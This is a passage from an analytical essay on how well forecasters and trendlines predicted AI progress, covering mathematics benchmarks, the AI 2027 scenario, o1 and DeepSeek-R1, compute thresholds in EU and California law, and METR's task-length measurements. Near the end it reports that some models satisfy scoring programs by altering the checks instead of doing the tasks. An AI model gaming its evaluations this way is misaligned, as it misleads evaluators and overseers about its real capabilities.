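log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

One bit is modest evidence, enough that an observer who had trusted both men equally should now trust Yudkowsky's view twice as much as Christiano's. Christiano thought even this might be too strong, since neither had studied the question for long.

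AI systems reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had won. All the systems failed on problem 6, usually the hardest, so Christiano's more confident prediction, about the hardest problem, was still correct after that year's contest. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several systems got full marks a year later.

The participants in the 2022 tournament had also made forecasts about the gold medal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group assigned to the outcomes of four AI questions.

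| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasters overestimated how far the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would fall and how much carbon dioxide machines would take out of the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. But they seem to have expected too little growth in AI spending. Both groups predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence called this far too low and expected a run to cost over $1 billion by 2025.

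Across all 38 questions that the Institute could score, individual participants failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend, which is some support for trusting trendlines. But the program did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, so its success is weak evidence that trendlines can predict sudden gains like Minerva's. A forecaster who relied on the trend published with MATH would have been badly wrong.

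By 2025, however, the Olympiad result was not a complete surprise. In April 2024 researchers reported a system that solved 27 of 30 past Olympiad geometry problems, slightly more than the average gold medallist. That July, Google DeepMind announced a silver-medal performance, and the price on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, implied about a 69 per cent chance of gold by the end of 2025. The intermediate step that Christiano expected came only a year before the gold. A government that needed three years to prepare would have had to start when most forecasters still thought gold very unlikely.

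### Closer forecasts, and forecasts that ran ahead

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI scores on several benchmarks a year ahead. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports 421 respondents. One of the benchmarks was FrontierMath, whose problems are much harder than those in MATH. Many of the FrontierMath problems would take a professional mathematician hours or days. The table gives the median forecasts and results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

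| Benchmark | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 62% | 82% |

The survey respondents' forecast for FrontierMath was very accurate. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* shows a similar final estimate of 42.4 per cent from 22 forecasters. But the respondents were forecasting only one year ahead. Some answered after OpenAI had announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, so they had already seen much of the year's big change in method. The respondents also underestimated hacking scores by 20 points, and hacking is the listed skill that a government would most want to know about in advance.

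Their software forecast was too high, and other forecasts have also predicted faster progress than occurred. The best-known is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It describes AI systems taking over AI research and improving very rapidly by the end of 2027. The group's own *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. If that pace held, a development that the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three.

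Individual predictions differed widely from the 65 per cent average. Someone who had worked on the grading pointed out in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario. But the estimate of how much AI tools were speeding up AI research in early 2025 was too high, and the AI Futures Project explains that it made this estimate before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The group is candid about this, but it graded its own predictions, and the overall figure depends on which ones it chose to include and how it weighted them.

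The scenario was also not quite a forecast. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, one of its authors, said they had wanted it to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed, and that added detail makes any story less likely to come true. When they began writing, its timeline was close to the median estimate of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, so he saw about an even chance that events would take longer. Readers who treated the 2027 in the title as a firm date were more confident than he was.

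*2025 in AI predictions* lists several other people who were further off, having expected too much of that year. Elon Musk said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human". Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have an AI system able to prove theorems as well as he could. None of this happened in 2025. The list is not a random sample, since people remember bold predictions, but it shows that an official in 2024 could easily have found public forecasts of much faster progress than occurred.

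Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance at around 6 per cent, using its own definition of powerful AI. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says a more precise one, with intermediate predictions that people could check, would have been better. Without them, observers can't find out that a forecast was wrong until its date arrives.

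### Direction, date and confidence

Forecasters rarely got the direction of change wrong. They expected scores on MATH and MMLU to rise, and both rose. Even most sceptics about Olympiad gold thought AI would win it eventually. In that sense, the public record gave strategic warning that machines would become good at mathematics.

Forecasters did much worse on dates. The 2021 forecasts for MATH were three years too late, not much better than the CIA's error of nearly four years on the Soviet bomb. *AI 2027* was too early on most of what its authors measured. Moving every forecast forward by a couple of years would not fix this, because the direction of the error varies by subject. The 2021 forecasts were too low on mathematics and too high on altered images, and those from late 2024 were too low on hacking and too high on software. On earlier Metaculus questions about AI, forecasters had,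 if anything, tended slightly to expect too much progress.

The most consistent failing was overconfidence. If the 90 per cent ranges from 2021 had been sound and the four results independent, the chance of two or more falling outside their ranges would have been only about 5 per cent. The results were not really independent, since better language models raise scores on both MATH and MMLU, so this is weaker evidence of overconfidence than the 5 per cent figure suggests. The superforecasters' 2.3 per cent for Olympiad gold is harder to excuse, because there was so little data to support a firm opinion either way. McLau's 60 per cent for a Millennium Prize problem was also overconfident, but too high rather than too low.

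Steinhardt did better in 2022 partly because he had practised giving wider ranges. For MATH in 2024, his median was 80.7 per cent, almost the same as the tournament experts' 80, but he thought a very high score was more likely than they did. A planner may find such a wide range unhelpful, because it covers both a model that still makes many mistakes and one that makes almost none, but it is safer than a narrow range that is wrong.

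How much the overconfidence matters depends on how a government responds to small probabilities. The experts didn't expect AI to win gold either, giving it only an 8.6 per cent chance. But if they had given the same chance, about one in twelve, to a dangerous capability appearing within three years, that would have been reason enough to start preparing. At 2.3 per cent, or about one in forty-three, officials dealing with other emergencies could more easily have decided to wait.

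## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1: progress that training compute did not show

Some of the people who forecast FrontierMath scores so well at the end of 2024 had already seen OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Its predecessor, o1, released on 12 September 2024, did far better than OpenAI's earlier models at mathematics, science and programming, although it had probably taken little more training compute. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched o1 with R1, which took less training compute than outsiders estimate for GPT-4. Someone who judged AI progress by the size of training runs had no reason to expect either model.

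### How a model learns to reason

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Users could already get ordinary models to do this with a suitable prompt, but OpenAI trained o1 to do it well. OpenAI described its method only in outline, while DeepSeek gave a much fuller account of its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek first trained V3, a language model, in the usual way to predict text. It then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training software strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. DeepSeek used tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems with a single final answer and programming problems with tests. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. A simple program rewarded an attempt for a correct answer and for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format.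 Nobody marked the reasoning or showed the model how to reason.

The software then compared each attempt with the other 15:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore builds on what the model can already do occasionally. A tester who gave V3 many tries at each problem could have found some of these skills before DeepSeek strengthened them.

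During this training, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students. Its attempts grew longer, although nothing in the reward favoured length. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often. Accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt. The resulting model, R1-Zero, produced text that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make the released model, R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and further training on general tasks.

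### What o1 gained, and how much depended on the user

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, the company's leading general model at the time. The first four rows give the percentage of questions each model answered correctly in one attempt, and the last row gives each model's rank among human competitors. Newer models have long since passed these scores.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
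|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 74.4 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 94.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 50.6 | 77.3 |
| MMLU | 88.0 | 90.8 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 11th percentile | 89th percentile |

OpenAI also reported that o1's accuracy on AIME rose smoothly with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with inference compute, which a trained model uses while answering. OpenAI's charts plotted compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required multiplying the compute, much as in the scaling laws for loss.

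A model's score therefore depends partly on how much its user spends. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74 per cent on AIME. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83 per cent, and using a scoring model to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 per cent. OpenAI also entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, placing it at the 49th percentile. When OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. An official who had tested it only under the contest's rules would have underestimated what it could do for someone with a large budget and a way of checking answers.

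The gains were also uneven. In *OpenAI o1 results*, the ARC Prize Foundation asked why o1 had scored only modestly on the foundation's test of abstract visual puzzles when it did so well on mathematics. For some writing tasks, people who compared answers from GPT-4o and an early version of o1 did not prefer o1's.

### What a watcher of training compute would have expected

According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, o1 most likely took less than 20 per cent more training compute than GPT-4o. If OpenAI had spent that extra compute on ordinary training, loss would have fallen by less than 1 per cent under the 2020 scaling law. A watcher tracking training compute would have expected a model almost indistinguishable from GPT-4o.

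Epoch AI estimated the size of the surprise by fitting a curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's ordinary models. By that curve, such a model would have needed about nine times as much compute as GPT-4o to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. The compute of the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year, so growth in compute alone would have taken about 16 months to produce the gain that the new training method produced at once.

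The figure of nine is rough, because Epoch AI had few data points and its estimates for different models and tests range from no gain to a hundredfold gain. Part of the gain also comes from inference. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning, Epoch AI attributes about half the gain to training and half to the longer answers. The tests also favour reasoning models, since most have answers that are easy to check and developers can train on similar problems. On about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones. Epoch AI considers it hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a particular test.

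Aschenbrenner had given some notice that such gains were possible when he listed longer reasoning among his "unhobblings" earlier in 2024. This was a correct strategic warning about the source of progress, but it came without a trend line, and OpenAI published its charts of accuracy against compute only when it announced o1.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, departed even further from the trend. OpenAI had increased training compute around a hundredfold with each whole-numbered version of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have taken 10²⁷ operations to train if that pattern had held. It probably took fewer than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor.

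Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the choice with a simplified example. Before reasoning models, a developer might have spent $200 million on pre-training, the long first stage of predicting text, and $2 million on the training that follows. With the new methods, the same $2 million of later training could give equal performance after $20 million of pre-training. OpenAI could not easily apply these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, because it lacked the time to run the additional experiments and gather the additional data. It was losing ground to Anthropic in coding and chose a smaller model that it could finish sooner.

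In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs grew much faster, at a rate that would give a more than fiftyfold increase over the same period, but they did not necessarily produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, did not clearly outperform smaller rivals. Anyone who ranked models by training compute would have paid most attention to some of the wrong ones. Epoch AI expected training compute to return to its earlier growth with GPT-6, because companies could not keep increasing the later stage of training so quickly for much more than a year.

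### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The company reported scores for both R1 and OpenAI's o1 on 11 benchmarks, and o1 did better on six of them and R1 on five. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and charged $2.20 per million output tokens, whereas OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts the pre-training of V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the lowest outside estimate for GPT-4. It puts the first round of reinforcement learning at another 6 × 10²³, based on a guess that the model wrote about 65,000 attempts at each training step. DeepSeek's paper now says it wrote 512, so that stage probably used much less compute. Even with the higher estimate, R1's total is well below GPT-4's.

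R1's training cost caused more confusion than its compute. Epoch AI estimated about $5 million for pre-training and $1 million for the rest. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek* later reported a total of $294,000, citing DeepSeek's paper in Nature, but that sum excludes V3's pre-training. None of these figures includes salaries or failed experiments.

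Langan Riekhof and Lin use R1 as their main example of a strategic technological surprise. They say R1 shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers, because DeepSeek's papers and other signs of its progress were public. They blame the surprise on too little contact between officials and the researchers who had a more accurate picture.

The public record supports much of this. *The DeepSeek Series* lists four technical reports between January 2024 and January 2025, covering in turn scaling laws, a memory-saving design, V3 and R1. When V3 appeared in December, the programmer Simon Willison noted within days, in *DeepSeek v3*, that DeepSeek had spent about $5.6 million on a model comparable to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta had used eleven times as many chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* called V3 extremely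 good for the compute it had used. An official who read either analysis had a few weeks' notice that DeepSeek could build a strong model cheaply.

It is less clear that researchers expected R1 itself. Langan Riekhof and Lin support their claim about researchers with a single web page of comments by Stanford faculty. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, reports that many of America's leading AI developers were surprised too. The two accounts may concern different things. As with the mathematics forecasts, the direction of progress was easier to foresee than its timing. A researcher who had read the V3 paper would have known that DeepSeek was capable, but could still have been surprised that it needed only four months to catch up with o1.

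Langan Riekhof and Lin also describe a failure of imagination. American export controls had cut China off from the most advanced chips, and outside observers assumed that Chinese companies could not make up for this. The shortage was real, but DeepSeek's engineers found ways to need fewer chips by tailoring their software to the ones they had. DeepSeek's H800 chips exchange data more slowly than the H100s available to American companies, so the engineers arranged for parts of the model that often work together to sit on nearby chips. The observers had relied on the chip shortage much as the CIA's analysts relied on the Soviet shortage of uranium.

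The Cipher Brief agrees that there were public signs. From 2023, Chinese media published admiring profiles of DeepSeek that described its ambitions and its large new office. Hangzhou, where the company has its headquarters, ran China's biggest voucher scheme for buying compute, worth up to 250 million yuan a year. These are weak signals, since an analyst could have found glowing profiles and local subsidies for many Chinese start-ups. They stand out mainly because DeepSeek succeeded. The technical reports, which an analyst could read without local knowledge, were much better evidence.

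Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, and the article infers that the intelligence agencies had not warned them. Outsiders cannot confirm this because the agencies' work is largely secret. The article also cites reports that some Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as the autumn of 2024. If so, some people in government knew of the company before the public excitement about it. On 20 November 2024 DeepSeek added a preview of its reasoning model to the chatbot and claimed that it performed about as well as OpenAI's early version of o1. Anyone who used the chatbot after that date could have anticipated R1, but there is no sign that these employees told policymakers.

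### Compute as a trigger in law

Legislators have used training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model that used less compute. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The California law places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

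R1's training compute fell below both legal thresholds, although the model performed about as well as the best one OpenAI then sold. Inference compute doesn't count towards either threshold, so a user can raise a model's score by paying for a thousand attempts at each problem without changing the model's legal status.

What counts as training compute can also be unclear. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier reasoning model, and its article on GPT-5 asks whether a model's training compute should include the compute used for its "teacher" model. The question matters because training on a teacher's output takes little compute. In the last stages of building R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by an intermediate model. Epoch AI's assumptions about the length of these examples imply that the fine-tuning took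 less than a thousandth of the compute used for pre-training. Epoch AI concludes that such examples are enough to turn an ordinary model into a competent reasoner.

### How efficiency lowers the line

A fixed threshold also weakens as algorithms and data improve. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed for a fixed capability after t years is

C(t) = C(0) / gᵗ

A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today, exactly California's threshold, will need a ninth as many in two years if efficiency improves threefold each year, and a thirty-sixth as many if it improves sixfold.

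| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after two years | Time until it falls below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 12 months |

At the lower rate, California's law would stop covering a model with this capability almost immediately, but the EU's presumption would still apply two years later. At a rate of 6, the model would by then need less compute than DeepSeek used for V3, and a capability that started at the EU's threshold would need about 2.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

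Nobody knows which row is right. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three estimates of about 3 or 4 times a year, one of them from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds published estimates from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its writer's best guess is 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Over two years, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall by a factor of 4 at the low end of that range and 2,500 at the high end. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds a still higher rate by counting only the models that reached each level of performance with the least compute.

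The estimates differ partly because researchers have little data and partly because they may be measuring different things. Much of the gain probably comes from better training data, including text written by stronger models, which a company can use only after somebody has built those models. Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. In one set of experiments, replacing an older network design with a modern one cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 at 10¹⁵ operations and by a factor of 26 at thirty times that scale. Developers with little compute may therefore gain less from new methods than the averages suggest.

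### Why leaders stay ahead while the capability spreads

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) separates two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more people can reach it. The performance effect improves the performance that a given budget buys, which helps the leaders as well as small developers trying to catch up.

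In a simplified example, a company can buy 100 units of compute a year and a university can buy 1. A dangerous capability needs 1,000 units at today's efficiency, and efficiency improves tenfold each year. The company reaches the capability after one year, when its 100 units are equivalent to 1,000 today. The university reaches it after three years. By then the company's 100 units are equivalent to 100,000 today, still a hundred times what the university has, and the company may have found further capabilities that nobody else has. If the company looks for the dangerous capability and reports it, society gets two years' notice of what the university will be able to do.

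Real leaders may pull further ahead, since they have raised their spending faster than others and keep some improvements secret. They lose ground if performance reaches a ceiling where more compute hardly helps. The notice also shrinks if someone publishes a model's parameters, because everyone else then gets the capability without training anything. DeepSeek published R1's parameters about four months after OpenAI announced o1. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that most capabilities of leading models will be widely available within a year. A government that first learns of a danger from the leading company's tests may have no more than a year to prepare.

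### Compute thresholds as a first filter

The case for thresholds depends on dangerous general capabilities usually appearing first in the models with the most compute. If they do, a government that watches the largest training runs can expect to see them there first. Pilz and colleagues add that a company with a large computing cluster can run many copies of a model at once, which is a reason to watch clusters even after training has ended.

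Compute is also a practical measure because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when no benchmark score exists yet, and can disclose the amount without revealing much about its methods. Regulators can use a compute threshold to choose which few companies to question and which models to test, while almost everyone else avoids the paperwork. A crude measure may be good enough for this, since a model that crosses the threshold need not be dangerous to be worth checking.

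Such a filter misses models like R1, and it also misses specialised systems. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, and that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Lowering the threshold each year to keep up with efficiency would catch more such models, but it would also bring in a growing number of small developers. Leaving it unchanged lets a regulator see where capabilities first appear but not how they spread. Pilz and colleagues accept that oversight of compute may be inadequate if individuals can eventually cause great harm with cheap models.

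The o1 and GPT-5 cases raise a different problem, because the new capabilities came from one of the biggest companies but not from an unusually large training run. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5 took less compute to train than its predecessor. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, which a threshold for a single model ignores. A threshold based on a developer's total compute would have kept OpenAI under scrutiny, but it might still have missed DeepSeek, which trained V3 on 2,048 chips. Officials in 2024 had to read DeepSeek's papers to learn what the company could do.

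## METR's task-length measurements: a public trend that changed speed

Training compute did not indicate what o1 and DeepSeek-R1 could do, because much of their ability came from how their developers trained them. METR, whose tests of GPT-4 Aschenbrenner cited, avoids this problem by testing finished models, so its results include gains from any source. Since March 2025 it has published a chart of how long a task the leading models can complete. This is the closest public trend to the kind Aschenbrenner had in mind. Within a year, though, METR's newest estimate of the trend's speed was more than twice the original one.

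### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions, needs no outside knowledge of a project and ends in a result that a computer can check. METR measures a task's difficulty by paying skilled people to do it as fast as they can and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people average about five years of relevant experience. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates.

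The model then attempts each task six times, with software that lets it use tools. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the time the task takes a person, and β a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives 0.8.

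A model's 50 per cent and 80 per cent horizons can be very far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives them as 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes for that model. These two points are enough to determine the curve, and the other rows of the table follow from it.

| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 20% | 52 hours |
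| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The last row is only illustrative. METR publishes no 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The table still shows how much the choice of 50 per cent matters.

The name is also easy to misunderstand. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take a person, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. In METR's tests, GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

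### The series and its speeds

The first five rows below come from the table METR (2026) published in January with a revised set of tasks. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and those for Claude Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
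| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | METR's result: May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

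*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019. Steady doubling fitted much better than the two alternatives METR tried, a straight line and a curve that shoots up to infinity. The paper added that the trend might have accelerated since 2024. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* described the possible new rate as a doubling every four months.

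In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 over the long run in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). He had seen reasonably strong arguments that horizons would reach eight hours by then. GPT-5 had reached a little over two, so he concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

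In METR's January 2026 table, the doubling time depends on the starting year. It was 196 days over the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Estimates published later in the year were about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), calculated 4.2 months for METR's 80 per cent horizon, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave "roughly every four months" for METR's trend.

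Some of the acceleration came from a change in the test. In January METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. On the new set its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which made the trend line steeper. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with the old tasks and 89 with the new ones, although METR did not use exactly the same models for both figures. METR called the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

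### A forecast from February 2025

Suppose an official had wanted to know in early 2025 what the best models would do a year later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. If the horizon doubles every D days, then after d days it is

H = 60 minutes × 2^(d/D)

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 346 days later.

| Doubling time | When METR published it | Forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 |
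|---|---|---|
| 207 days | March 2025 | 3.2 hours |
| About 4 months | July 2025, as a possibility | 7 hours |
| 89 days | 29 January 2026 | 15 hours |

METR measured a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The doubling time that METR had the most data for in 2025 gave a forecast nearly four times too low. The 89-day doubling time came closest, but nobody could have used it to prepare, because METR published it only a week before the model came out and fitted it to models released during the year being forecast. An official who took the possibility of a four-month doubling time seriously in the summer of 2025 would have expected a seven-hour horizon, with about half a year's notice. That forecast was too low but fell within METR's confidence interval for the model.

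The comparison is approximate, partly because METR corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, between the 60-minute and 12-hour estimates. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR's note on the mistake, puts the effect on recent models' estimates at up to 20 per cent. Uncertainty about the starting point matters more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon could have been from 32 to 106 minutes, which alone gives the four-month forecast a range of under 4 hours to nearly 13.

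By the end of January 2026 all three rates were public, which allows a fairer test. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in METR's table, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 283 days after Opus 4.5. Over that time, doubling every 207 days would raise the horizon to 14 hours, doubling every four months to 27, and doubling every 89 days to 48. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that METR's tests in November put Astra's horizon at about a human work week. If that means 40 hours, the result fell between the two faster forecasts. The match is only rough, because METR had changed its tasks again by then and the figure comes from the press. Still, a forecast based on the long-run average would have been badly wrong for a second time.

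One of METR's own researchers came close to doing so. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the researcher describes calculating at the start of 2026 that the long-run trend implied a task length of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent progress had perhaps been faster, the researcher raised the median forecast to 24 hours. A month later, when the researcher wrote the piece, that already felt "much too conservative". The researcher had all the data and knew that progress might have sped up, but adjusted the forecast by only a few hours.

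An error in the rate matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. Suppose a government had been worried about models that could do a month's work, or 160 hours. Going from one hour to 160 takes 7.3 doublings.

| Doubling time | Date of a 160-hour horizon, counting from February 2025 |
|---|---|
| 207 days | April 2029 |
| About 4 months | August 2027 |
| 89 days | December 2026 |

All three dates come from METR's published figures, and the earliest and latest are 28 months apart. That gap is smaller than the CIA's error on the Soviet bomb, but a programme to secure computer networks could easily take longer than the shortest of these warnings.

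### Why the measurement ran out

To place a model on the curve, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. By early 2026 it was running short of the harder ones. The January revision had raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even this enlarged set "nearly saturated".

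Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the interval for its task length runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model would be no better than Claude Opus 4.5 at the lower end and twelve times as good at the upper end. Lee reports that METR's staff asked people not to treat the result as certain, and he concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

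Claude Mythos Preview exceeded what METR could measure. Only five of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours, Metavert notes, so METR had almost no tasks of the length at which the model would begin to fail half the time. METR reported the result as "at least 16 hours" and noted on its chart that measurements above that length were unreliable. Readers could therefore no longer see from the chart how fast models were improving when they most needed to know.

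Cheating also complicated the measurements. Some models satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, for example by altering the check itself. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. In June 2026 it gave three task-length estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs where the model cheated, and considered none of them robust.

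A made-up example shows why the scoring matters. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 57 per cent if METR discards those attempts. The tasks would be beyond the model's 50 per cent horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. Each rule is defensible, because a model that cheated might or might not have been able to do the work.

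METR also has limited staff, and each evaluation takes at least one or two weeks. In August 2026 its chart still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

The replacement task set came on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Until then, the best-known public trend in AI had gone about six months without a reliable new point at its upper end. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new set includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Faisal gives the new doubling time as 3.6 months.

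Newsroom America also told its readers that the original chart had shown a doubling every four months, when it had shown one every seven. A reader who knew only the newer figure would not have realised that the trend had already changed speed once, and might have been too confident that it would not change again.

### Epoch AI's capability index

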